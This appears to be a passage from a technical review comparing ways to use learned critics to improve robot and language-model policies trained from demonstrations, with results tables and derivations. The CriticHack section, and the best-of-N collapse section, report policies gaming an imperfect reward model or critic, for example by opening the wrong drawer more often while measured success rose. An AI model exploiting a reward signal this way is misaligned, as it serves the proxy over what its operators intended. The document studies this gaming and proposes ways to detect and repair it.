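Finally, the evidence goes out of date as the policy improves. A better policy proposes different candidates, and the value of the same action can change because the policy acts differently afterward. Amin and colleagues therefore retrained their value function after every round of data collection, starting from the original pretrained model each time to avoid gradual drift.

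Liu and colleagues updated their critic continuously while the robot practised inserting the plug. After 30 minutes of practice, RetraQ's policy succeeded in 98.3% of trials and the best alternative's in 95.0%. Without practice, and with the first of their two fixed critics, the success rates were 76.7% and 63.3%. Practice raised success by more than the choice of method did, although it changed the policies as well as the critics.

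## Ranking candidates or following the gradient: the measured comparisons

However a critic was trained, engineers can use it to rank the policy's candidates, or they can follow its gradient, either raw or corrected. Several studies from 2026 compare these options, but only some use the same critic for every method.

### What ranking can prevent

Best-of-N is popular for robots because it needs no change to the policy. *IDQL* (2023) ranks samples from a cloned diffusion policy with a critic trained by IQL. V-GPS, the method of *Steering Your Generalists* (2024), ranks the actions of large pretrained robot policies.

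Ranking limits the damage a bad critic can do, because every candidate comes from the policy. If the policy proposes a given kind of movement with probability p, best-of-N executes it with probability at most Np, whatever the critic's scores, while gradient steps have no such limit.

Within that limit, ranking still favours candidates that the critic overestimates. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the winner's score is then too high by 0.10 with 4 candidates, 0.18 with 16 and 0.21 with 32. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-ranked of 16 candidates scores about 0.25 above the average, and half of that gap is real improvement while the other half is the critic's error.

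Ranking does harm when the critic's largest errors are overestimates of bad movements. Suppose 1% of a policy's candidates would jam the plug, and the critic gives those the highest scores. The robot then jams the plug in 4% of its decisions with N = 4, 15% with N = 16 and 28% with N = 32. A larger N provides more good candidates for an accurate critic to pick from, but it also raises the chance of including one that a bad critic overrates.

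### QGF against best-of-N

Zhou and colleagues compared best-of-N with QGF, their method of adding the critic gradient during denoising. Both used the same cloned policies and IQL critics on 20 simulated tasks. QGF did better than best-of-4 and slightly worse than best-of-16. Drawing four candidates with QGF and ranking them matched best-of-16. The best guidance strength for this combination was 3 to 12 times smaller than for QGF alone, so ranking seems to have replaced much of the gradient guidance.

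Zhou and colleagues report that best-of-N needs orders of magnitude more computation than QGF. A simple count of network passes suggests a smaller gap. With ten denoising steps, best-of-16 runs the policy network 160 times per decision, while QGF runs it ten times and computes ten critic gradients. A computer can also generate the 16 candidates in parallel, so the robot may not wait much longer. For a large critic, computing the gradients can also take a lot of computation.

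Other ways of using the gradient can do much worse than QGF. With the same critic, taking a few gradient steps on the finished action succeeded in 12% of runs on average, compared with 53% for QGF.

### A case where ranking collapsed

Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three large robot models. Their own method, AGF, trains a small network to predict the critic gradient carried back through the remaining denoising steps. For each task, all the methods below used the same critic, which had learned from the policy's own runs. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks, LIBERO-Pro varies the scenes in those tasks, and RoboCasa simulates kitchens. The figures are average success rates in percent:

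| Method | SmolVLA on LIBERO | π0.5 on RoboCasa | MolmoAct2 on LIBERO-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.9 | 44.0 | 75.0 |
| Best-of-N | 68.4 | 45.6 | 4.3 |
| QGF | 70.8 | 46.3 | 76.1 |
| AGF | 71.5 | 46.6 | 76.2 |

With MolmoAct2, best-of-N almost always failed, although every candidate came from a policy that succeeds three times in four. Kim and colleagues checked that they had not reversed the ranking or used the wrong critic. They attribute the failure to over-optimisation. The critic learned from a finite number of runs, so it was reliable only for actions that the policy produces often. Ranking independent samples favoured unusual actions whose values the critic overestimated, whereas QGF and AGF made small corrections around the policy's usual path.

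As evidence, they point out that the winner's predicted advantage over the average candidate grew with N while success fell. On one group of tasks, the advantage rose from 0.22 to 0.34 to 0.45 as N went from 4 to 8 to 16, and success fell from 10.4% to 2.0% to 0.6%. The falling success rate is much stronger evidence than the rising advantage, which would appear even with a perfect critic because the maximum of more samples is higher. For normally distributed scores, the advantage would grow by 72% between N = 4 and N = 16, and on the four groups of tasks it grew by between 58% and 99%.

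Rare fatal actions cannot be the whole explanation. On the tasks that vary the object, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 83% of runs without guidance. Suppose a run fails only if the robot executes a fatal action, and the critic picks a fatal candidate whenever there is one. Best-of-4 would then still succeed in 0.83⁴, or 47%, of runs, but it succeeded in only 1%. The selected actions must have done damage that built up over a run. For example, a slight lean to the left does little harm if the next sample is as likely to lean right, but a critic that always picks the leftmost candidate would steadily push the arm off course.

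Drawing every candidate from the policy did not make ranking safer than following the gradient. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Kim and colleagues could turn the gradient methods down to a weak setting but never tried ranking fewer than four candidates. The gradient methods gained only about one percentage point with MolmoAct2, which is little evidence that the critic's gradient was accurate.

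### RetraQ's comparison on LIBERO

Liu and colleagues did not test best-of-N, but they separated the raw gradient from RetraQ's two corrections, the gradient filter and the map R that pulls the updated action back towards the policy's usual ones. On LIBERO, each method started from the same cloned policy and kept training it on guided actions while the policy practised. These are the final success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for every method except cloning:

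| Method | Spatial (6 tasks) | Goal (10 tasks) | Object (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.3 | 69.0 | 55.3 |
| Training on the policy's own actions | 35.7 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Raw gradient | 59.3 | 67.9 | 56.6 |
| Filter only | 63.5 | 70.9 | 57.8 |
| Raw gradient, then R | 75.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 |
| Filter, then R (RetraQ) | 78.1 | 81.3 | 66.4 |
| Q-VGM | 70.6 | 73.6 | 59.9 |
| FlowDPG | 60.4 | 68.1 | 49.3 |

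Most of RetraQ's gain came from R, which added 5 to 16 points over the raw gradient. The filter added another 2 to 4 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

Cloning may be the wrong baseline for judging the raw gradient, which looks useless next to it. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on its own unguided actions, success fell by 9 to 28 points. Compared with that result, the raw gradient raised success by 8 to 24 points. The gradient apparently contained useful information, but only enough to offset the damage from the repeated training. R may also have limited this damage, but they did not test R without the critic on LIBERO. On a simulated cube-moving task, R alone gave a success rate of 0.25%, so it was no help there without the critic.

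On the cube task, the raw gradient was also nearly as good as RetraQ, at 97.0% compared with 98.8%. A critic can evidently have a usable gradient on one task and need correcting on another.

### Why FlowDPG did worse than in its own paper

FlowDPG did worse than cloning in all three groups of LIBERO tasks, although it had beaten cloning on both of Shi and colleagues' own robot tasks. Part of the difference could be chance, because FlowDPG's results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points, and it trailed cloning by only 1 to 6 points.

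The reward is another likely cause. The critics on LIBERO learned only from whether and how soon the robot succeeded. Shi and colleagues had already found that FlowDPG lost its advantage over cloning when they rewarded only final success, so the LIBERO result may reflect the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues also wrote their own version of FlowDPG, and researchers usually know the best settings for their own method better than for someone else's. Their results on the cube task suggest that something other than the missing filter went wrong, because FlowDPG reached only 4.5% while the plain raw gradient, which has no filter either, reached 97.0%. The LIBERO results alone don't show that FlowDPG does not work, since it improved on cloning in a task of moving a can, from 53.0% to 64.3%. RetraQ reached 70.3% on that task.

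### The dispute over the Jacobian

Zhou and colleagues got better results when they left out the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the estimated finished action changes with the noisy action. Liu and colleagues got slightly better results with a Jacobian. The findings are compatible because the two methods use the Jacobian at different points and for different purposes.

During denoising, the chain rule calls for the Jacobian to convert a slope at the finished action into a slope at the noisy one. The trouble is that it can change abruptly. Suppose operators move to −1 half the time and to 1 the other half. For a perfectly trained policy with noisy action x at time t, the Jacobian is

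J = t/(1 − t)² × (1 − tanh²(tx/(1 − t)²)).

At t = 0.8, J is 20 when x = 0, 1.4 when x = 0.1 and 0.03 when x = 0.2. Guidance that includes J would therefore give a very strong push exactly between the two movements and almost none a short distance to either side. Real actions vary more smoothly, which makes the effect less extreme.

RetraQ applies its Jacobian to a finished action, which is normally already close to one of the policy's usual movements. It does this to remove the part of the critic gradient that the data don't determine. The calculation also differs, because RetraQ multiplies by J while the chain rule uses its transpose (J with rows and columns swapped). The two would be equal for a perfectly trained policy, but in a policy that Liu and colleagues trained on 16-dimensional actions, their results differed by about 92%.

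Including the Jacobian mostly had modest effects. Over Zhou and colleagues' four simulated environments, QGF averaged 53% success without the Jacobian and 48% with it. Most of this gap came from a puzzle, where success fell from 48% to 33% with the Jacobian. In two of the other three environments, the version with the Jacobian did slightly better. It also learned more slowly when the policy practised on the puzzle, but finished level with the other version or slightly ahead. One would expect these results if the Jacobian makes the gradient more accurate on average but noisier.

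Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with shared critics. Keeping the Jacobian of the one-step estimate gave 68.5% success on LIBERO, compared with QGF's 70.8%, and made little difference on the other benchmarks. AGF keeps the Jacobians of all the remaining steps. Its success rate on LIBERO was 71.5%, or 70.3% without averaging over perturbed actions. In simulation, AGF and QGF were statistically indistinguishable.

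On a real robot, AGF succeeded in 84% of 75 trials, QGF in 68% and the unguided policy in 67%. These results do not settle the dispute, because each guided method used the guidance strength that had worked best in simulation, and QGF might have done better with one chosen on the robot.

The benefit of RetraQ's filter is also uncertain. On the can task, it turned the gradient by about 45 degrees and raised success by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 8.7. On the cube task, it shortened the gradient by more than half but barely changed its direction. RetraQ sets the length of the step separately, so the filter had almost no effect on the step.

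### Selecting actions or updating the policy

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, asked whether a critic is more useful for selecting actions or for training the policy. They let π0.5 practise picking up objects in simulated homes, on up to 144 tasks at once, and compared three methods. The first cloned the robot's own successful runs. The second left the policy unchanged and used the critic to pick the best of 32 sampled actions. The third, OGPO, trained the policy to produce actions with high critic scores. It does this by making sampled actions more or less likely according to their scores, so it does not need the critic's gradient.

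When the robot practised several tasks at once, best-of-32 beat cloning by 15 to 21 points on those tasks, and OGPO beat cloning by 43 to 50. With enough training tasks, both critic-based methods also beat the original policy by up to 39 points on objects the robot had never practised with.

Selection still had an advantage on some unfamiliar objects. After practice on 144 tasks, none involving wine bottles, the robot picked up wine bottles in 44% of runs with best-of-32 and 12% with OGPO. OGPO's rate was well below the original policy's. Best-of-32 leaves the original policy unchanged, so it kept any skill with bottles that the policy already had. OGPO's updates seem to have overwritten some of that skill.

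Best-of-32 worked here even though best-of-4 had collapsed with MolmoAct2. One plausible reason is that Korniak and colleagues trained their critic over ten rounds of new runs, which could correct its overestimates, whereas Kim and colleagues trained theirs once and then froze it. The two studies also used different policies, tasks and critic networks, so this explanation is a guess.

### Which comparisons share a critic and a budget

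Some of these experiments compare ways of using one critic, and others compare whole training procedures:

| Comparison | Same critic? | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation | Yes | Same policy and training data; best-of-N uses more computation per decision |
| Kim and colleagues, simulation | Yes | Same policy and denoising steps; best-of-N uses more computation per decision |
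| Liu and colleagues, plug insertion without practice | Yes | Same policy and median distance moved |
| Liu and colleagues, LIBERO | No | Same starting policy; each method collects its own data |
| Korniak and colleagues, simulated homes | No | Same starting policy and number of practice runs; different split of training steps |

When each method trains its own critic, a small early lead can grow, because the better method collects more successes, which may improve its critic and then its policy. This could explain part of RetraQ's lead on LIBERO, so that lead does not show how much better RetraQ would be with a fixed critic. On plug insertion, where the critic was fixed, RetraQ's lead over FlowDPG was too small to rule out chance.

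None of the critics in these comparisons learned from successful demonstrations alone.

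## How much a handful of demonstrations can teach a critic

The critics in the main experiments learned from very different data. This table includes An and colleagues' test on human recordings, which has the smallest dataset:

| Critic | What it learned from | Only demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, QGF | 100 million steps of mixed quality per environment, and 1 billion in two harder ones | No |
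| Liu and colleagues, plug insertion without practice | 270 trials from a few critical moments, about a third of them successful | No |
| Shi and colleagues, FlowDPG before practice | Human demonstrations (number not stated), scored by a model of task progress | Yes, plus stage labels |
| Luo and colleagues, VINS | 100 or 200 successful runs per task | Yes |
| An and colleagues, EDAC on the pen task | 25 human recordings, about 5,000 steps | Yes, plus a dense reward |

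VINS alone learned from only successful runs and how long they took, and it ranks predicted states instead of following a gradient. So none of these experiments tests the gradient of a critic that learned from a few successes without further labels. Shi and colleagues came closest with the version of FlowDPG that rewarded only final success. It performed slightly worse than cloning, even though it had apparently also learned from practice on the robot.

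VINS's 100 demonstrations are also more than a handful. Luo and colleagues may have used as few as ten on an easier reaching task (the number is 10 in their results but 100 in their text). But cloning alone succeeded 98.6% of the time on that task, so VINS's 99.3% is weak evidence of what ten demonstrations can teach a critic.

### When a critic can improve on cloning an expert

With so few direct tests, theory might help predict whether a critic adds anything to expert data. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) derived bounds on how much return each approach loses compared with the best possible policy. They assume a finite number of states, M, and a return of at most 1 per run, for example when only success earns a reward. N is the number of recorded steps, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead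 matter (100 for γ = 0.99).

A further number, C, measures how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour. For every state and action, one divides how often the best policy would produce that pair by how often the data contain it, and C is the largest of these ratios. Data from a perfect expert have C = 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the losses are at most

cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + MH/N,

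offline reinforcement learning: √(CMH/N) + CMH/N.

The second bound holds for an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions. If C = 1 and MH/N = 0.01, cloning loses at most about 0.01 and offline reinforcement learning at most about 0.11. Kumar and colleagues also prove that no method that learns from a fixed dataset of perfect expert data can guarantee a loss much below MH/N. This loss comes entirely from states missing from the recordings, where a critic has no more information than a cloned policy.

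These guarantees are uninformative for twenty ten-second demonstrations. With N = 6,000 and H = 100, MH/N exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, when the task has more than 60 distinct states. A real robot has a continuous range of states, so its performance depends on how the networks generalise between them, which the theory does not cover.

The comparison changes if the expert is slightly imperfect or the robot starts from different positions than the expert did. With C = 1.01 and H = 100, the first term of the cloning bound is already 0.5, and collecting more of the same kind of data does not reduce it. The bound for offline reinforcement learning barely changes.

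### Critical states

A critic may help even when the demonstrations are nearly perfect, if only a few moments of the task require precision. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many actions are nearly as good as the best one. A gripper far from an object can approach it in many ways, but only a few movements work when it grasps the object. In a non-critical state, a policy trained by reinforcement learning can use any good action, while a cloned policy is trained to reproduce the expert's choices.

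Offline reinforcement learning can be proven to do at least as well as cloning, but the proof requires demanding conditions. Critical states may take up at most 1/H of the time, or 1% for γ = 0.99. If inserting a plug takes one second of a ten-second run, critical states already take up about 10%. The proof also requires the data to contain every action in every state at least a minimum number of times. Demonstrations with only one action per state don't meet this condition, and a critic trained on them cannot learn which actions to avoid.

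The argument also implies no advantage for the critic in the critical states, where the two approaches do equally well. That is discouraging for plug insertion, because the robot usually fails where precision matters. Liu and colleagues address this directly with 270 trials that compare different movements from those critical states.

### Thousands of successes, and a few human recordings

Kumar and colleagues first tested the theory in small grid worlds. Cloning did best when the expert and the learner started from the same places, but offline reinforcement learning did much better when they didn't. They then compared cloning with CQL, the method that penalises unseen actions, on simulated robots.

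In three tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. The expert data for each were 5,000 successful runs of a scripted controller. For the tasks with a simulated hand, people had recorded the demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues replaced the benchmark's usual reward for the hand, which includes bonuses for intermediate steps, with a reward of 1 for success. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

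| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, standard settings | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Same, after closing another drawer | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Same, after moving an object | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hand: hammering | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Hand: opening a door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
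| Hand: turning a pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

The drawer results are the best evidence that a critic can learn something useful from successes alone. With tuning, CQL beat cloning by 9 to 32 points on the same data. But that data consisted of 5,000 scripted runs, 250 times as many as twenty demonstrations, and the script's small variations may be more informative than a careful operator's.

The gains also depended on tuning. With standard settings, CQL beat cloning on only one of the three drawer tasks. Kumar and colleagues then adjusted the networks to reduce overfitting or underfitting, without running the robot again. The demonstrations were the same before and after tuning, so the improvement must have come from how the networks generalized from them. Twenty demonstrations provide much less data for checking such choices.

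The human recordings are closer to a handful, since An and colleagues' 25 pen recordings come from the same benchmark. On these recordings, tuned CQL lost its advantage over cloning, averaging 77.1% on the three hand tasks in the table against cloning's 76.8%. Both scored 0 on a fourth task, moving a ball.

Replacing the expert runs with noisy ones had a much larger effect than tuning. For the last column, Kumar and colleagues made the scripted controller less reliable, so it opened and closed drawers correctly only 40–50% of the time. From 5,000 of these runs, CQL learned policies that succeeded 86–92% of the time. Policies cloned from the same number of perfect runs succeeded at most 33% of the time. The theory predicts such an advantage on long tasks. If the noisy data cover the states the best policy visits well enough, the loss bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with the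 square root of the task length H instead of with H, so a task four times as long only doubles the bound.

This agrees with Park and colleagues' advice to collect data that cover more states. When noisy expert data are hard to get, Kumar and colleagues suggest running a cloned policy and keeping its recordings, including the failures.

CQL trains its own policy together with the critic, so these experiments do not directly test whether a critic can guide a different policy. Using a critic that estimates the value of the recorded behaviour to guide a frozen policy is closer to a single step of improvement. On noisy Atari data, a method limited to one such step scored 26 on Breakout and 30 on Asterix, compared with CQL's 87 and 158, but did slightly better than CQL on Pong and Q*bert.

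In later experiments, Shi and colleagues tested FlowDPG on disturbances that did not appear in the demonstrations. After training on demonstrations alone, it recovered in 86% of 50 trials when someone dislodged an earbud it had already inserted, and in 70% when someone rearranged the objects while the robot was reaching for one. Practice raised these rates to 92% and 88%. Shi and colleagues did not report how the cloned policy handled these disturbances, so it is unclear how much of the initial 70% was due to the critic.

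### Borrowing a critic's knowledge from other robots

A critic might need fewer demonstrations if it could already recognize failure. Robometer and RoboReward are pretrained vision-language reward models that score a robot's camera images against a written instruction. Robometer learned to estimate progress within a run and to judge which of two runs is better, using successful, mediocre and failed runs from many robots.

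Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, compared such models on data excluded from the reward training. One measure is how closely the predicted progress follows the order of events in a run, and another is how well a model ranks runs by quality. Both are 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for guessing:

| Model | Progress within a run | Ranking of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |
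| RoboReward-4B | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| FIERCE | 0.96 | 0.66 |

If no runs tie, a ranking score of 0.64 means the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order, and 0.51 means about 76%. A critic that has to choose among candidates needs to rank them, which is evidently harder than following progress. Another model in the comparison scored 0.95 on progress but only 0.47 on ranking.

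A few demonstrations can adapt such a model, but the simplest kind of adaptation changes little. In their policy-learning experiments, Tan and colleagues calibrated Robometer on ten demonstrations with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an increasing function of itself. This can correct scores that are generally too high or too low, but it cannot reverse the order of two runs, so best-of-N would choose the same candidate, apart from ties. If Q is differentiable, an increasing function h(Q) has the gradient h′(Q)∇Q, so a gradient step of fixed length would move the action in the same direction as before.

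Robometer also has no action input. It scores camera recordings, so it cannot provide a gradient with respect to an action the robot has not yet taken. Engineers can train a separate critic using Robometer's scores as the reward, as Shi and colleagues did with their progress model, but that critic still has to extrapolate to unrecorded actions.

FIERCE adds a second output that does take the proposed action as input and estimates the risk that the run will fail. On tasks held out from training, it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one 82% of the time, or 69% when the model had seen only the first half of each run. Tan and colleagues adapt this output using both successful and failed runs from the new task. They caution that predicting failure does not establish that the score can rank alternative actions.

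### What happens when a policy optimises a pretrained reward

A critic that scores recorded runs accurately may become unreliable once a policy learns to raise its scores. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind VINS, tested this in *CriticHack* on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They looked for the wrong-object failure, in which the robot opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one.

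Each run started from a cloned diffusion policy and trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 episodes. Five runs used Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward, and five others used the simulator's measure of task completion. The labels for the results came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which was never given to Robometer.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
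|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B (three runs) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policy began with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures. Training with Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5.4 to 13.0. RoboReward-8B had a similar effect, so the problem is not limited to one model. The success rate rose in both cases, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

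Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time on the initial policy's runs. In most of those failures the robot achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. The figure was only 54% for wrong-object failures, barely better than guessing. Wrong-object runs made up just 17% of the failures, so the overall figure would still have been about 76% if Robometer had ranked every one of them above every success.

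A simple calculation shows why both outcomes rise. If training penalises departures from the original policy, the best policy has the same form as the one QGF aims for, but applied to whole runs. It multiplies each run's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the run's reward and β the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose every run received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would become less common. Under mild optimisation, opening the wrong drawer can become more common just because it scores above the average run, even if opening the right drawer scores higher.

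Confining the robot to the policy's existing movements did not prevent the problem. In another experiment, Luo, Xu and colleagues froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, a form of latent steering. With one of two training algorithms, the selector came to choose mostly the sequences Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell in both runs.

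The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo, Xu and colleagues transferred the simulation-trained policies to the arm without further training and ran 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true reward. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward.

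### Which extra examples would help

These results partly support using pretrained models. In simulation, Robometer increased success by about three quarters as much as the true reward did, without any outcome labels for the task. But more demonstrations of the same task would be unlikely to reveal its errors, because they would not include mistakes such as opening the upper drawer when asked to open the middle one.

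The policy's own runs do contain this mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues propose collecting 120 to 512 of these runs before training, labelling their outcomes and comparing the average score for each outcome. If wrong-object failures score above the runs they could replace, training is likely to make them more common. The test predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase, and the rate fell to zero.

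They could also repair the reward without labels, but only in simulation. After each run, they put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. The average score for wrong-object failures then fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all runs. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward.

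Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend training reward models with examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Demonstrations of other tasks could supply some of these with little extra work, since a recording of someone opening the upper drawer is a failure if the instruction was to open the middle one. Tan and colleagues mention that the preference examples used to train this kind of model include runs paired with the wrong instruction. The wrong instruction would probably have to differ from the right one in a detail as small as which drawer to open, because Robometer scored openings of the middle drawer higher even when the instruction was to open the upper one.

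## Language models trained from demonstrations

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A demonstration is an expert's written answer to a prompt, and behaviour cloning on these answers is called supervised fine-tuning. Most prompts come with only one expert answer, so a critic trained on demonstrations alone has the same gap in its data as in the plug task when it has to score the different answers that a model proposes.

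Learning from demonstrations is easier in some ways with text than with robots. A language model can write 16 answers to the same prompt, while it is hard to have a physical robot make repeated attempts from exactly the same starting state. There is also no need to learn a dynamics model, because each new token is added to the end of the text. But the extra answers are unlabeled, so the critic can't learn from them alone which ones are good.

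### Scores instead of gradients

A joint command can change by 0.02 radians, but no word lies 0.02 away from "because". A critic of text therefore usually acts through its scores, either to rank finished answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage of

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

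It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If four answers score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the first three each have an advantage of −0.58 and the last has 1.73.

The model learns only from answers it has written, so an arbitrary slope in the critic between or beyond those answers has no direct effect. Errors can still accumulate, because each update makes answers the critic overrates more common in the next group. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same weakness as FlowDPG's fixed relative step length. Scores of 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.006 give the same advantages as before, so a critic that has learned almost nothing can change the model as much as one that has learned a lot.

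### Self-play fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to any answer, which allows it to double as a critic. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used this in a method called SPIN. In each round, the current model p_old writes an answer y′ to a prompt x that already has a demonstrated answer y. A new model p, which starts as a copy of p_old, then minimises the average of

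log(1 + exp(−λ[log(p(y|x)/p_old(y|x)) − log(p(y′|x)/p_old(y′|x))])),

where a larger λ keeps p closer to p_old. With λ = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If p doubles the probability of the demonstrated answer and halves that of the model's own answer, the loss falls to 0.22.

The formula comes from a contest between a critic f, which should score y above y′, and a policy that maximises f minus λ times its KL divergence from p_old. The best policy is proportional to p_old exp(f/λ), the same form that QGF aims for. Solving for the critic gives

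f(x,y) = λ log(p(y|x)/p_old(y|x)) + c(x),

and the unknown c(x) cancels when f compares two answers to the same prompt. Training the critic and training the policy therefore become a single step.

Chen, Deng and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from about 200,000 dialogues. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 prompts from those dialogues raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while further supervised fine-tuning added less than one point. SPIN's gains shrank from round to round. In theory, training stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The critic then scores all answers equally, like GAIL's discriminator when the policy matches the expert, so the demonstrations limit how much the model can improve.

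### Seven demonstrations from one person

SPIN's 50,000 examples are far from a handful. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed DITTO for someone who wants a model to write the way they do and can offer fewer than ten examples. DITTO briefly fine-tunes the model on the examples, samples several answers to each prompt, trains on comparisons, and repeats with fresh samples. Each training batch mixes three kinds of comparison:

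- 70% prefer a demonstration to an answer from the current model.
- 20% prefer a demonstration to an answer from an earlier version of the model.
- 10% prefer an answer from a later version to one from an earlier version.

The loss has the same form as SPIN's, except that p_old stays fixed at the briefly fine-tuned model.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors of emails, blog posts and news articles, with GPT-4 judging which of two texts was closer to the author's real writing. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four example emails and then compared the methods' outputs without knowing which was which. These are the average win rates against the other methods, in percent:

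| Method | 20 authors, 7 demonstrations each | 16 participants, 4 demonstrations each |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77.1 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 58.8 | 51.6 |
| SPIN | 56.8 | – |

With so few examples, SPIN did worse than plain cloning. Shaikh and colleagues' ablations on the emails and blog posts suggest why. DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 45.8% when they updated p_old every round, as SPIN does, which probably led to overfitting. It fell to 57.3% when they sampled all of the model's answers at the start. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, so this second result is fairly direct evidence for contrasting them with the policy's current candidates. Adding demonstrations had diminishing returns. Going from one to three improved the win rate by about 12%, and going from one to seven by about 15%.

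DITTO is the best evidence that fewer than ten demonstrations can teach a useful preference, but its task suits the method. The model could already write a competent email, so the examples only had to convey one person's style. DITTO also treats nearly everything the model writes as worse than the demonstrations, which is almost true by definition when the goal is to sound like a particular person. On the plug task, the same assumption would mislabel the policy's successes, as GAIL does.

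It is also doubtful whether the critic inside such a model could score another model's answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared these implicit critics with reward models that output a score directly. Both had learned from labelled comparisons instead of demonstrations. On familiar maths data, both picked the better answer about 97% of the time. When the test answers differed from the training data in their tokens, the direct models were still right 92% of the time, but the implicit ones fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. The weakness is specific to that kind of shift, since after training on general chat, the implicit models did better than the direct ones in new domains, at 72% against 62%.

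### Inverse reinforcement learning for text

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), it has the same objective as cloning by supervised fine-tuning, with the added constraint that the model must be optimal for some reward. Training usually alternates between the reward and the model, as in GAIL. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a temporal-difference term to the fine-tuning loss, much as *IQ-Learn* learns Q directly.

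*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that a critic trained to separate expert demonstrations from the model's answers can detect subtle differences between the writers that have nothing to do with quality. It suggests instead contrasting the original model's answers with those of the same model after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Both sets then come from closely related models, but the critic can learn only about improvements that fine-tuning has already made.

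*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that gives the critic only eight numbers describing each answer: its length, some topic proportions, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The critic is a simple classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers. It scored a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for answers aimed at adults and 91% for those aimed at children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from one model, its choice beat a random candidate in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues point out that ranking one model's answers is a different task from recognising an expert's, and that the 16 answers were often very similar.

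PARED did more as a reward for training, where the classifier kept learning from the model's latest answers. These are win rates against the original model, in percent:

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| PARED alone | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5 | 85.8 |

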